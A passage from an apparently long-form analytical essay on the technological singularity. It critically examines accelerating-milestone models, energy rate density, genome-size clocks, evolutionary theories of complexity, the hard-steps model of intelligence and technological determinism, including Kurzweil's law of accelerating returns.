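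To get from dates to complexity, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. If all 28 milestones are equally important, the complexity added by milestone $i$ is

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $I$ is the shared importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100. Nothing about the steam engine or the first cell enters the calculation except its date, so "complexity" here is just another name for how often milestones occur.

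Modis fitted two curves to these values, measuring time by each milestone's number in the list instead of by year. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so the gaps shrink by a little more than half each time. In the logistic fit, the complexity added per milestone peaks around the 28th and then falls. The two curves match the data about equally well except at the latest point, which the exponential overestimates. The exponential forecast puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic forecast puts the next two in 2033 and 2078.

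The first curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. The gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite total, as do Alexander's doubling times, each of which is half the one before. If we continue the series past its fifth forecast, infinitely many milestones occur by about the end of 2021. The curve used to support an approaching singularity therefore contains a finite-time singularity at a date that has already passed.

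The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list, from the origin of life to the information revolution, in which each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.7. In 2018 the historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev showed that a hyperbola fits this list very well. If gaps shrink by a constant factor, the time left until the series converges is always the same multiple of the current gap, so the number of milestones per year is proportional to

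$$\frac{1}{t^* - t}$$

where $t^*$ is the final date. Korotayev got 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the one that Kurzweil used. Both are strikingly close to von Foerster's 2026, but Korotayev did not expect a runaway. He took the date as the point at which acceleration would give way to a slowdown. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, treats the work of Modis, Panov, Korotayev and Kurzweil as one accelerating model, and argues that no real trend continues all the way to its singularity.

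### Has complexity peaked?

Modis concluded in 2002 that complexity was near its maximum and would soon begin to decline. In his later paper, he looked for the five milestones that the exponential curve had placed between 2009 and 2021 and found none. He wrote that there had been many small advances, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

The check seems decisive against this particular runaway curve, which predicted five milestones by 2021 and infinitely many soon afterwards. He was judging his own forecast, however, and may have missed some milestones because important events often look minor at first. Anyone impressed by recent AI might also count a milestone around 2022, but one late milestone would not make the forecast correct.

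The evidence that complexity is falling is much weaker. The gaps between the last five milestones are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each of the first two is about 2.5 times as long as the next, and the pattern breaks only at the final gap, which ends with the Internet in 1995. If we date the Internet from 1969 instead, when the first computers joined its predecessor ARPANET, the final gap is 19 years and the pattern continues. Evidence that the universe's complexity has peaked shouldn't depend on which year we choose for the Internet.

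Modis also appeals to thermodynamics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, disorder increases throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The separate layers and the uniform mixture are easy to describe, while the swirls in between are not. He therefore defines complexity as the rate at which entropy (roughly, disorder) increases. The coffee example describes a closed system, but the Earth constantly receives sunlight and radiates heat. Modis himself describes the world of the 28 milestones as an open system. Complexity may well have to fall eventually in a universe that runs down, but we can't infer from this whether the fall starts in the 1990s or in many billions of years.

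The forecasts also give dates but not events. For 2033, Modis suggests a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering. Boyer's list included two undated future milestones: human activities devastate the environment, and then humans disappear.

### Equal space for unequal spans

The most serious objection to all these lists comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who made two of his own. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he noted that breakthroughs in computing seemed to come twice as fast each time. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer from the 1830s, the founding work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. He expected the next radical change by 2015 and the end of the series between 2030 and 2040.

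His second series covers 40,000 years of human history. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) counts the dates back from about 2040 in powers of two, using a human lifetime of roughly 80 years as the unit. The bow and arrow comes $2^8$ lifetimes before then, and writing $2^6$. Each date has an error bar of about 10%. At $2^8$ lifetimes, or about 20,000 years, that allows a window of some 4,000 years, in which it would be hard not to find something important.

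Schmidhuber then asked whether the whole pattern might come from the way people remember. History books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie, so that the last decade gets as many pages as a century in the distant past.

Suppose, for example, that a historian records one event each time the distance to the present halves: 320 years ago, 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10. A historian writing in 2000 will list events in 1680, 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980 and 1990, a series that converges on 2000. One writing in 1500 will list events in 1180, 1340, 1420, 1460, 1480 and 1490, which converge on 1500. Even if important events occurred at a steady rate, they would seem to speed up in both lists because each historian left out more of the old ones.

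Real events can give the same result. A European in 1500 might have listed the First Crusade (1096), the Black Death (1347), Gutenberg's printing (about 1454) and Columbus's first voyage (1492). The gaps are 251, 107 and 38 years, and if they kept shrinking at that rate, they would reach zero around 1516. Modis, making his list 500 years later, grouped printing, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into one milestone.

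His list fits the memory rule remarkably well. Sorting its milestones by age gives these counts:

| Years before 2000 | Number of milestones |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 |

(Two milestones are more recent and two are 10 billion years old or more.) Each row covers ten times as many years as the row above it, yet the number of milestones hardly changes.

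This doesn't prove that memory is the cause, because a truly hyperbolic history would look the same to anyone living near its final date. If the hyperbola is real, lists compiled in 1500 and 2000 should give the same final date, whereas a memory effect would make the date later in the later list. Lists that historians made centuries ago could therefore help to settle the question. For now, the missing milestones of 2009 to 2021 are evidence against the hyperbola, and the agreement between Panov, Kurzweil and Modis adds little support for it, because they all looked back from about the same year.

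### Energy per gram

A physical measurement might avoid these problems. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, proposes energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per gram of its mass. He measures energy in ergs, and 10,000 erg/s/g equals one watt per kilogram.

Dividing by mass has a surprising effect. The Sun emits about $4 \times 10^{33}$ ergs per second, but it weighs $2 \times 10^{33}$ grams, so each gram accounts for only 2 ergs per second. A gram of human brain uses about 75,000 times as much. These are some of Chaisson's values:

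| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Most advanced plants | about 10,000 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 64,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop | 280,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Car | about 1,000,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |

This roughly matches the order in which these things appeared. Chaisson finds that the values rose faster in biological evolution than before life, and faster still in cultural evolution. Values for particular kinds of system often level off in an S-curve, so he regards the overall rise as the sum of many S-curves. He rejects the inference that complexity is declining, because it still increases when its growth slows. He also thinks a technological singularity is near, but regards it as only one of many evolutionary milestones.

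It is unclear whether energy rate density measures complexity. The laptop scores higher than the brain, and a bare computer chip scores far higher still, because a computer's case and battery add weight but use little power. A chip that weighs half a gram and draws 50 watts would score about $10^9$, several thousand times the brain's value. Chaisson replies that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence, and that computers score highly because they process data so fast.

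That reply doesn't work for devices that process no data. An empty one-kilogram kettle that draws three kilowatts scores $3 \times 10^7$, slightly more than a jumbo jet, and adding a litre of water halves its score. Chaisson also suggests that more complex human tasks need more energy, but his value for cutting down trees (80,000) is higher than for playing the violin (50,000). The measure appears to track power and lightness, which complex things often need but simple things can also have.

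Chaisson's suggestion that rising energy rate density may be the underlying reason for Moore's law also fits the history of computers poorly. His values rose only about fourfold from ENIAC to a recent laptop, and the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s has a higher value than the laptop. By comparison, if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, it grows about ten-billionfold in 50 years.

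LePoire adds that the measure ranks stars above the galaxies that contain them, and that its results depend on where we draw a system's boundary. A brain, for instance, can't work without a body. For human society, Chaisson divides the world's energy use by the mass of the people alone, leaving out buildings and roads. If we include human-made objects, which weigh roughly a trillion tonnes, society's value falls from 500,000 to below 200, far below a plant's and not much above an ageing red giant star's.

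The historical figures for energy use are more useful without the claim about complexity. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) estimates average power use per person at 0.1 kilowatts for australopithecines about 3 million years ago, 0.2 for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 0.6 for early farmers, 1.6 for industrial societies 200 years ago and 2.6 for the world today. The average doubling time over these intervals falls from 2.7 million years to about 200,000, then to 7,000 and then to under 300. The early values are rough, but the acceleration can't come from the spacing of the dates, because steady exponential growth would give the same doubling time in every interval.

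This is good evidence that human energy use accelerated, but not that it will keep accelerating. In the United States, energy use per person peaked in the 1970s, though Chaisson expects the world average to go on rising.

### The genome as a clock

Genomes offer a measure for life before humans. The total amount of DNA is no use, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than people do, much of it repeated or without any known function. The geneticist Alexei Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, therefore estimated how much DNA is both functional and non-redundant. He used five groups:

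| Group | Time of origin (billion years ago) | Functional DNA (million base pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | about 2 | 2.9 |
| Worms | 1 | 73 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 |
| Mammals | about 0.1 | 480 |

A straight line through the logarithms of these sizes gives 7.8-fold growth per billion years. When Sharov varied the two earliest points within their likely errors, the figure ranged from 4.6 to 15.3. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) gives a doubling time of about 376 million years, although 7.8-fold growth implies about 340 million.

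Even if we accept these numbers, a constant doubling time is only exponential growth, so they can't give a date for a singularity. The individual steps are also irregular, with a doubling time of about 570 million years between the first two groups, then roughly 230 million, 570 million and 200 million.

Sharov's choice of points is a bigger problem. For the first prokaryotes and eukaryotes he used the smallest genomes known today, which belong to parasites. Parasites often lose genes because their hosts provide some of what they need, so using their genomes as the early points exaggerates the rate of growth. If the first prokaryotes had 4 million base pairs of functional DNA, as many free-living bacteria do, growth from them to mammals would be only about fourfold per billion years. Sharov called his choice conservative, which it is for his main purpose of estimating when life began, because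 a steeper line reaches zero more recently.

He also left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates and he wanted to follow the "best performing groups". This choice is reasonable for tracing the upper limit of complexity, but a sample chosen for its growth can't show that life in general grows more complex at that rate. Eugene Koonin, who reviewed the paper, objected that only one of the five points represents prokaryotes, although they were the only life on Earth for its first 1.5 to 2 billion years. He knew of no evidence that their largest genomes had grown during that time or since.

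Extending the line back in time shows how unreliable it is. It reaches a single base pair about 9.7 billion years ago, more than 5 billion years before the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon concluded that life began elsewhere and came here as bacterial spores. Another reviewer of Sharov's paper, Chris Adami, compared the extrapolation to using four of his own marathon times to predict when he would break the world record.

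Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, reanalysed the five points and allowed for errors in their dates. Such errors flatten a fitted line, which makes life look older than it is. With typical dating errors of about 500 million years, the 95% range for life's origin included dates after the Earth formed. The data therefore can't rule out that life began on Earth, though they don't prove it.

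Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred*, repeats the method with more measures, including gene numbers and the energy needed to build a cell. Juckett gets an average starting date of 8.6 billion years ago and calls the work speculative. The main weakness, which adding measures doesn't remove, is the assumption that complexity has always grown at the same average rate on a logarithmic scale. If chemistry became complex quickly before the first cells and slowly afterwards, every measure would give a starting date that is too early.

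### From genes to civilisation

Sharov and Gordon find a dramatic acceleration, but only by moving from one measure to another. Genomes took about 376 million years to double, and brain size in the human lineage took about 3 million. For culture, they use the number of Chinese characters, which rose from about 2,500 to 47,000 in 3,200 years. They give a doubling time of 825 years, though their figures imply about 760. For modern civilisation, they use a doubling time of 20 years, since scientific papers doubled every 15 years from 1900 to 1960 and patents double about every 25.

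These doubling times are for different quantities. A brain twice as large isn't equivalent to twice as many patents, and a count of Chinese characters includes thousands that almost nobody uses. Choosing other quantities could give almost any final doubling time. If the series ended with transistors, for example, it would be 18 months. Sharov and Gordon reject that ending because one technology can advance much faster than civilisation as a whole. That seems right, but papers and patents are also only small parts of civilisation.

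They saw no sign of an approaching singularity. They expected the 20-year doubling time to remain stable, as they thought the genome's doubling time had for billions of years, but five scattered points are weak support for that analogy. They also expected progress in computing to be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades, because computation had become a cheap commodity. AI systems that depend on enormous amounts of computation have since made that prediction look poor.

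### What acceleration remains

The long early stretch of life's history is real. Rocks three billion years old contain no trace of forests or cities, and neither oversight by palaeontologists nor any theory of memory can explain that absence. Large changes in how living things are organised once took hundreds of millions of years, while people have transformed their way of life several times in the past 12,000 years.

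The acceleration seems to have come mainly from new ways of storing and passing on information. Following the astronomers Carl Sagan and Erich Jantsch, LePoire distinguishes three stages, in which change depended first on DNA, then also on behaviour and learning, and then mostly on culture. Genetic changes spread over many generations, an animal can learn within its lifetime, and writing lets people build on the work of others who died centuries ago. Each new method allowed faster change than the previous one, whatever first caused biological complexity to rise.

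This is an acceleration in steps, and it doesn't depend on a smooth curve. Growth in population and in energy use per person also sped up within human history, at least until the second half of the twentieth century. But we can't predict from a few steps of very different kinds when another will come, or how fast change will be afterwards.

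## Does evolution tend towards complexity, or did it arise by chance?

Nobody planned the growth of complexity before humans existed. It may have followed a law that technology could inherit, but it could also have been an accident or a by-product of aimless change. Biologists largely agree on the facts. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) cites several studies in which the most complex organisms grew more complex over time, measured by the number of cell types or the layout of the backbone, but finds no agreement on why.

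People often confuse the question of whether anything pushed life towards complexity with the question of whether creatures able to build technology were bound to appear. The answers can differ, because change with no direction can make some complexity almost certain, while even a strong push towards complexity might never produce creatures able to build technology.

### A random walk from a wall

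The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that complexity could rise even if evolution had no tendency towards it. Life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so lineages had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. Random change would therefore make a few of them more complex.

Suppose 16 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible. In each round, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay where they are.

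| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

After four rounds, the highest level has risen from 1 to 5 and the average from 1 to about 2.2, although no lineage had more than an even chance of rising in any round. Level 1 is still the most common, much as bacteria still far outnumber animals and plants. This is a passive trend. In a driven trend, changes in one direction are more likely than changes in the other. If three quarters of the lineages moved up in each round, only about a ninth of them would be at level 1 after four rounds.

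Average and maximum complexity rise whether the trend is driven or passive, so to tell the two apart, biologists have to look at lineages well above the minimum, which can become either simpler or more complex. Daniel McShea did this for mammal backbones in the 1990s and found about as many decreases in complexity as increases. That fits a passive trend, though one part of the body in one group of animals is weak evidence about life as a whole.

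Gould's model makes it almost certain that something more complex than a bacterium will evolve, given enough lineages and time, but it doesn't make brains or tools more likely than other complex outcomes. It also doesn't explain acceleration, because in a random walk a lineage's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. Getting twice as far takes four times as long unless the steps become larger or more frequent.

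### Replaying evolution in bacteria

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould argued that if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, it would turn out differently, almost certainly without humans. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that this requires some mutations to help only in combination with earlier ones. If every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, early accidents wouldn't limit what could happen later.

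In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski set up an experiment that can test this. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a small amount of glucose, where it doubles between six and seven times before the glucose runs out. The liquid also contains plenty of citrate to bind iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can revive later.

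In an evolution experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, none evolved the ability to live on citrate for more than 30,000 generations. Then, about 15 years into the experiment, one did. That population grew much larger, and a minority that still specialised in glucose survived alongside the citrate eaters. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that the other eleven populations still hadn't evolved this ability after 30 years. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020) reports that the experiment had by then run for more than 70,000 generations.

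In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) replayed the population's evolution by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in its history and looking for new citrate eaters. They wanted to know whether the ability to eat citrate came from one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve populations at any time, or whether it depended on earlier mutations. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. Some mutation before generation 20,000 must therefore have made citrate use more likely to evolve.

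In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues traced part of this history to a single gene, which mutated both before and after the bacteria gained the ability. The earlier mutation helped the new trait survive once it appeared.

But the ability to eat citrate is not always so hard to evolve. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported obtaining 46 separate citrate-eating strains of *E. coli*, some within a dozen generations, by giving the bacteria citrate and almost nothing else. Lenski's flasks get fresh glucose every day, so a weak ability to use citrate brings little benefit at first.

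History clearly affected which of the twelve populations found the new food, and when, but we can't conclude from this that the discovery was improbable for *E. coli* in general, let alone that the rise of complexity was. Chance and repetition can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) found that separate populations adapted in very similar ways, while many of their mutations were beneficial only after certain others had occurred.

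### Parts that drift apart

McShea and Brandon, in *Biology's First Law* (2010), propose that complexity tends to increase even without selection. They define complexity as the number of different types of part, or how much the parts differ. They usually illustrate the tendency with a new picket fence. The pickets start out the same, but grow more different over the years as each collects its own scratches and stains.

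If two identical parts, such as two copies of a gene, each have a property that randomly goes up or down by 1 every generation, the average squared difference between them after $n$ generations is $2n$. After 100 generations they typically differ by about 14, even though neither tends to go up or down. McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A quantitative formulation of biology's first law*, give this as the general reason for the law, since diversity and complexity are both variances, and variances tend to grow as random events accumulate.

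So chance itself can produce a tendency, much as in Gould's random walk, since identical parts can't become more alike. Brandon and McShea (2020), in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, compare the law to Newton's first law of motion, which describes what a body does when no force acts on it. But *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* notes that McShea and Brandon accept that real organisms are seldom, if ever, free of selection and other constraints, which can easily keep parts alike.

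A rotten fence is also more complex than a new one by this definition, but it works less well as a fence. Under the law, variety arises easily, which helps to explain why natural selection has variation to act on, but the law gives no reason to expect that variety to be useful.

Random change can also become permanent without being useful, according to a theory called constructive neutral evolution. Suppose one protein happens to stick to another and stabilizes it. The second protein can now tolerate mutations that would otherwise make it unstable, and after a few of these it can't work alone. The cell now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and the change is hard to reverse.

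### A law of function?

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) give selection the central role and apply it to nonliving systems as well as living ones. They argue that stars, minerals and organisms all have many components that combine in huge numbers of ways, and that some combinations last longer than others. The oldest minerals in the universe number only about 20, while Earth now has more than 5,900 known minerals. They propose a law that a system's functional information increases when many of its possible configurations undergo selection for some function.

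Functional information measures how rare a level of performance is. If $F$ is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as a given one, then

$$I = -\log_2 F$$

A strand of RNA with 10 units has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them can perform some reaction at a given speed, the functional information for that speed is 10 bits. If only one can do it faster, the functional information for the higher speed is 20 bits.

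This makes the law seem almost true by definition, because if selection keeps favouring better performance, and fewer configurations perform better, $F$ must fall. The substantive claim is that selection for function is common outside biology and often lasts a long time. Wong and colleagues accept that selection can stop, for instance when a planet freezes.

Functional information can increase without an increase in complexity in the ordinary sense. When small genomes copy themselves faster, selection may remove genes, and the information for fast copying can still rise. The formula applies to one function at a time, and Wong and colleagues admit that nobody can yet calculate it for most complex systems, because nobody can survey all their possible configurations. Yet *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) states that the functional information of the whole biosphere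 has "clearly increased", which may well be true, though they haven't measured it.

The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that evolution isn't driven towards complexity and that simple things remain everywhere. In their reply, Wong and colleagues agree that most of the universe is simple. They add that some systems, such as minerals, may approach a limit to their complexity, and that bacteria look simpler in isolation than in the communities where most of them live.

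They also suggest a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where acetylene might form graphene. The graphene could store hydrogen and so help renew the methane that keeps the moon's chemistry going. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene, but finding it would show only that it forms there, not that selection favoured it because it stores hydrogen.

Even if the law is right, it doesn't specify how fast systems evolve or what they evolve into, so we can't use it to show that intelligence had to evolve or to predict when anything else will. Wong and colleagues suspect that the law also applies to social systems and technology, but they leave that idea largely undeveloped.

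### What evolution has done more than once

If very different lineages keep arriving at the same solution, it probably didn't arise by chance. Image-forming eyes may have evolved about 40 times. The review *Evolution* (2010) adds that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating tail to swim with. Its subtitle calls evolution as predictable as any other science.

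Repeated evolution of this kind shows that some outcomes are likely once the right starting materials exist. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if life started from scratch, because the 40 cases of eye evolution aren't fully independent. Animals with eyes inherited light-sensitive proteins and many of the same genes from common ancestors.

The evidence from intelligence is mixed. Crows make tools and octopuses use them, even though the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm. But only one lineage has built radio telescopes, and survival doesn't seem to require much intelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, and that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy but makes up only 2% of its mass. He compares the crabs' record with the 300,000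 years of *Homo sapiens*, which is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a whole group and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. The comparison still counts against the idea that evolution generally selects for general intelligence.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked instead for changes in how life stores and passes on information. In 1995 they listed eight major transitions, including the origin of chromosomes, of cells with nuclei and of human language. In most of them, units that had reproduced alone could then reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, the mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria.

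Once the parts of a larger whole have lost the ability to live alone, the whole can't easily break up, so a gain in complexity tends to last. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. Several transitions, such as the formation of colonies in the Portuguese man o' war, had nothing to do with human origins. The last transition on their original list, to human societies with language, also doesn't fit the pattern, because people can still reproduce outside a society, while mitochondria can't reproduce outside a cell.

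### Did intelligence need several lucky steps?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our appearance that intelligence is very improbable. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and we appeared roughly halfway through. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because the two processes are unrelated. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer than a star lasts. It would then appear on very few planets, and tend to appear late on those because it needs most of the available time.

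His explanation was that evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps", each with an average waiting time much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of such a step is small and constant, so on the rare planets where it happens at all, it is equally likely to happen at any time in the habitable period. When $n$ steps all happen in the required order, their dates are like $n$ points thrown at random onto a line. On average they divide the line into $n+1$ equal parts, and step $m$ comes at

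$$\langle t_m \rangle = \frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}$$

where $t_h$ is the length of the habitable period. The difficulty of the steps doesn't appear in the formula. A step that takes 50 billion years on average gives the same dates as one that takes 50 trillion.

Later work suggests that Earth will become uninhabitable much sooner than Carter assumed, perhaps a billion years from now. We would then have appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits four hard steps. But estimates of the remaining time run up to 1.9 billion years, which would reduce the number of hard steps to between two and three.

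*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average about 840 million years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This fairly even spacing fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the model's supporters often use even spacing to choose the candidates.

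### Late because of oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. A step can look unique without being improbable. For example, it may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Chloroplasts, which let plants use sunlight, descend from bacteria that an ancient cell took in, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had taken in a different bacterium in much the same way 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

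The first success can also prevent a second. Established organisms may take all the available space, or change the planet so much that nothing could start the same way again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, destroyed the conditions in which life began. Sharov and Gordon suggest another possibility, that cells with nuclei came from perhaps 100 small innovations rather than one lucky merger.

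Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the atmosphere, whereas Carter had seen no reason for such a delay. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long term, and Earth has reliably had that much only since 420 to 400 million years ago. The planet was therefore uninhabitable for humans for about 91% of its history.

Oxygen explains the late arrival of humans better than the late arrival of animals. The first animals may have needed only 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen level, and by some estimates the air contained that much hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. The argument also depends on oxygen having been likely to build up. If it wasn't, the improbable steps were geological, and intelligence is just as rare. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

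Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused delays and builds them into the model. If the delays after earlier steps add up to $\Delta$, the last step comes on average at

$$\langle t_n \rangle = \frac{n\,t_h + \Delta}{n+1}$$

With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. His candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, and humans. He sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years, which he takes as a sign that our own step was unlikely. But a single wait of that length can't show whether the step was unlikely, because we would expect such a wait if the step usually takes 400 million years, and it could also happen by luck if the step usually takes 40 billion.

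Telescopes may soon provide better evidence. If Watson is right, planets with oxygen-rich air like Earth's should be so rare that we almost certainly won't find one, but if Mills and colleagues are right, such air should be common on old, Earth-like planets. Oxygen can also form without life, so astronomers would want to see methane alongside it. Even a clear detection would only remove photosynthesis from the list of hard steps. To learn whether intelligence is likely to follow, we would need signs of technology on another planet.

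## Can human choices change the course of technology?

Evolution had no designers, but every technology has people who design it, pay for it and use it, and any of them could in principle stop. Many writers on the singularity nevertheless describe technology as if these decisions made little difference. Critics call that view technological determinism. It combines four claims:

- No individual matters, because somebody else would soon have invented the same thing.
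- Societies cannot change how fast technology advances.
- Societies cannot change its direction, meaning which technologies they adopt and in what form.
- Societies cannot prevent a possible technology from arriving eventually.

These claims need different evidence. A government can delay a technology by 50 years without preventing it, and a country can vote to close its reactors even if every inventor is replaceable. The date of a singularity depends mostly on the speed of development, but whether one happens at all depends on whether anyone can prevent it.

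### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention needs able people and earlier inventions to build on. Every large population has able people, so the timing depends mainly on which earlier inventions exist. Once boats and steam engines exist, for example, somebody will probably combine them.

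Such a list leaves out anything that was possible for a long time before anybody thought of it. A later count gives a rough idea of how common that might be. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery within some period, and that $\mu$ of them succeed on average. The chance that exactly $n$ succeed is then

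$$P(n) = \frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!}$$

Under this formula, discoveries with three discoverers should be $\mu/3$ times as common as those with two. Merton counted 51 of the first kind and 179 of the second, so $\mu$ is about 0.85. That gives about a 43% chance that nobody succeeds and a 36% chance that exactly one person does. So even if multiple discoveries are common, a discovery that is ready to be made may have almost an even chance of having to wait. The psychologist Dean Simonton made a similar argument in the 1970s. The model is too simple, since it predicts only about 13 discoveries with more than three discoverers and Merton counted 34. Some problems evidently attract far more researchers than others.

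Losing one inventor therefore usually delays an invention, but the length of the delay varies greatly. Gray was at most hours behind Bell. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until other botanists reached similar results around 1900. If Mendel had never lived, genetics would probably have begun at about the same time.

Duplicate inventions by people working independently are fairly good evidence that few individuals determine whether something gets invented. This evidence doesn't cover the people who set budgets or pass laws, because their decisions have no independent duplicates to count.

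### A law that depends on spending

Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the view that technology advances at its own pace. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology and other evolutionary systems change at an exponentially rising rate. He argues this happens because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. When one technology nears its limits, he expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

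His mathematical version is short. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, $V$ the computing power that a dollar buys, and $N$ the amount of money that people spend on computation. Kurzweil assumed that $V$ is proportional to $W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power people buy, $NV$. Together these assumptions give

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,N\,W$$

where $k$ is a constant. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially at the rate $kN$. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. But people choose $N$. If they halved it permanently, every doubling would take twice as long, and if they stopped spending, growth would stop. Kurzweil's own equation therefore makes the speed depend on human decisions.

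His evidence is a chart of the calculations per second that \$1,000 could buy, starting with the mechanical machines of around 1900. The curve rises smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. The chart is weaker support than it looks for the claim that societies cannot change the speed, because its logarithmic scale hides delays. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a three-year delay lowers the curve by a factor of about 2.8. On a chart that spans 15 powers of ten, that is 3% of the height, too little to notice among the scattered points.

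None of these events was an attempt to slow computing, either. The Second World War sped it up, because the British government paid for the code-breaking computer Colossus and the US Army paid for ENIAC. The curve shows that computing progress can continue through events like these, but not what would happen if governments tried to hold it back.

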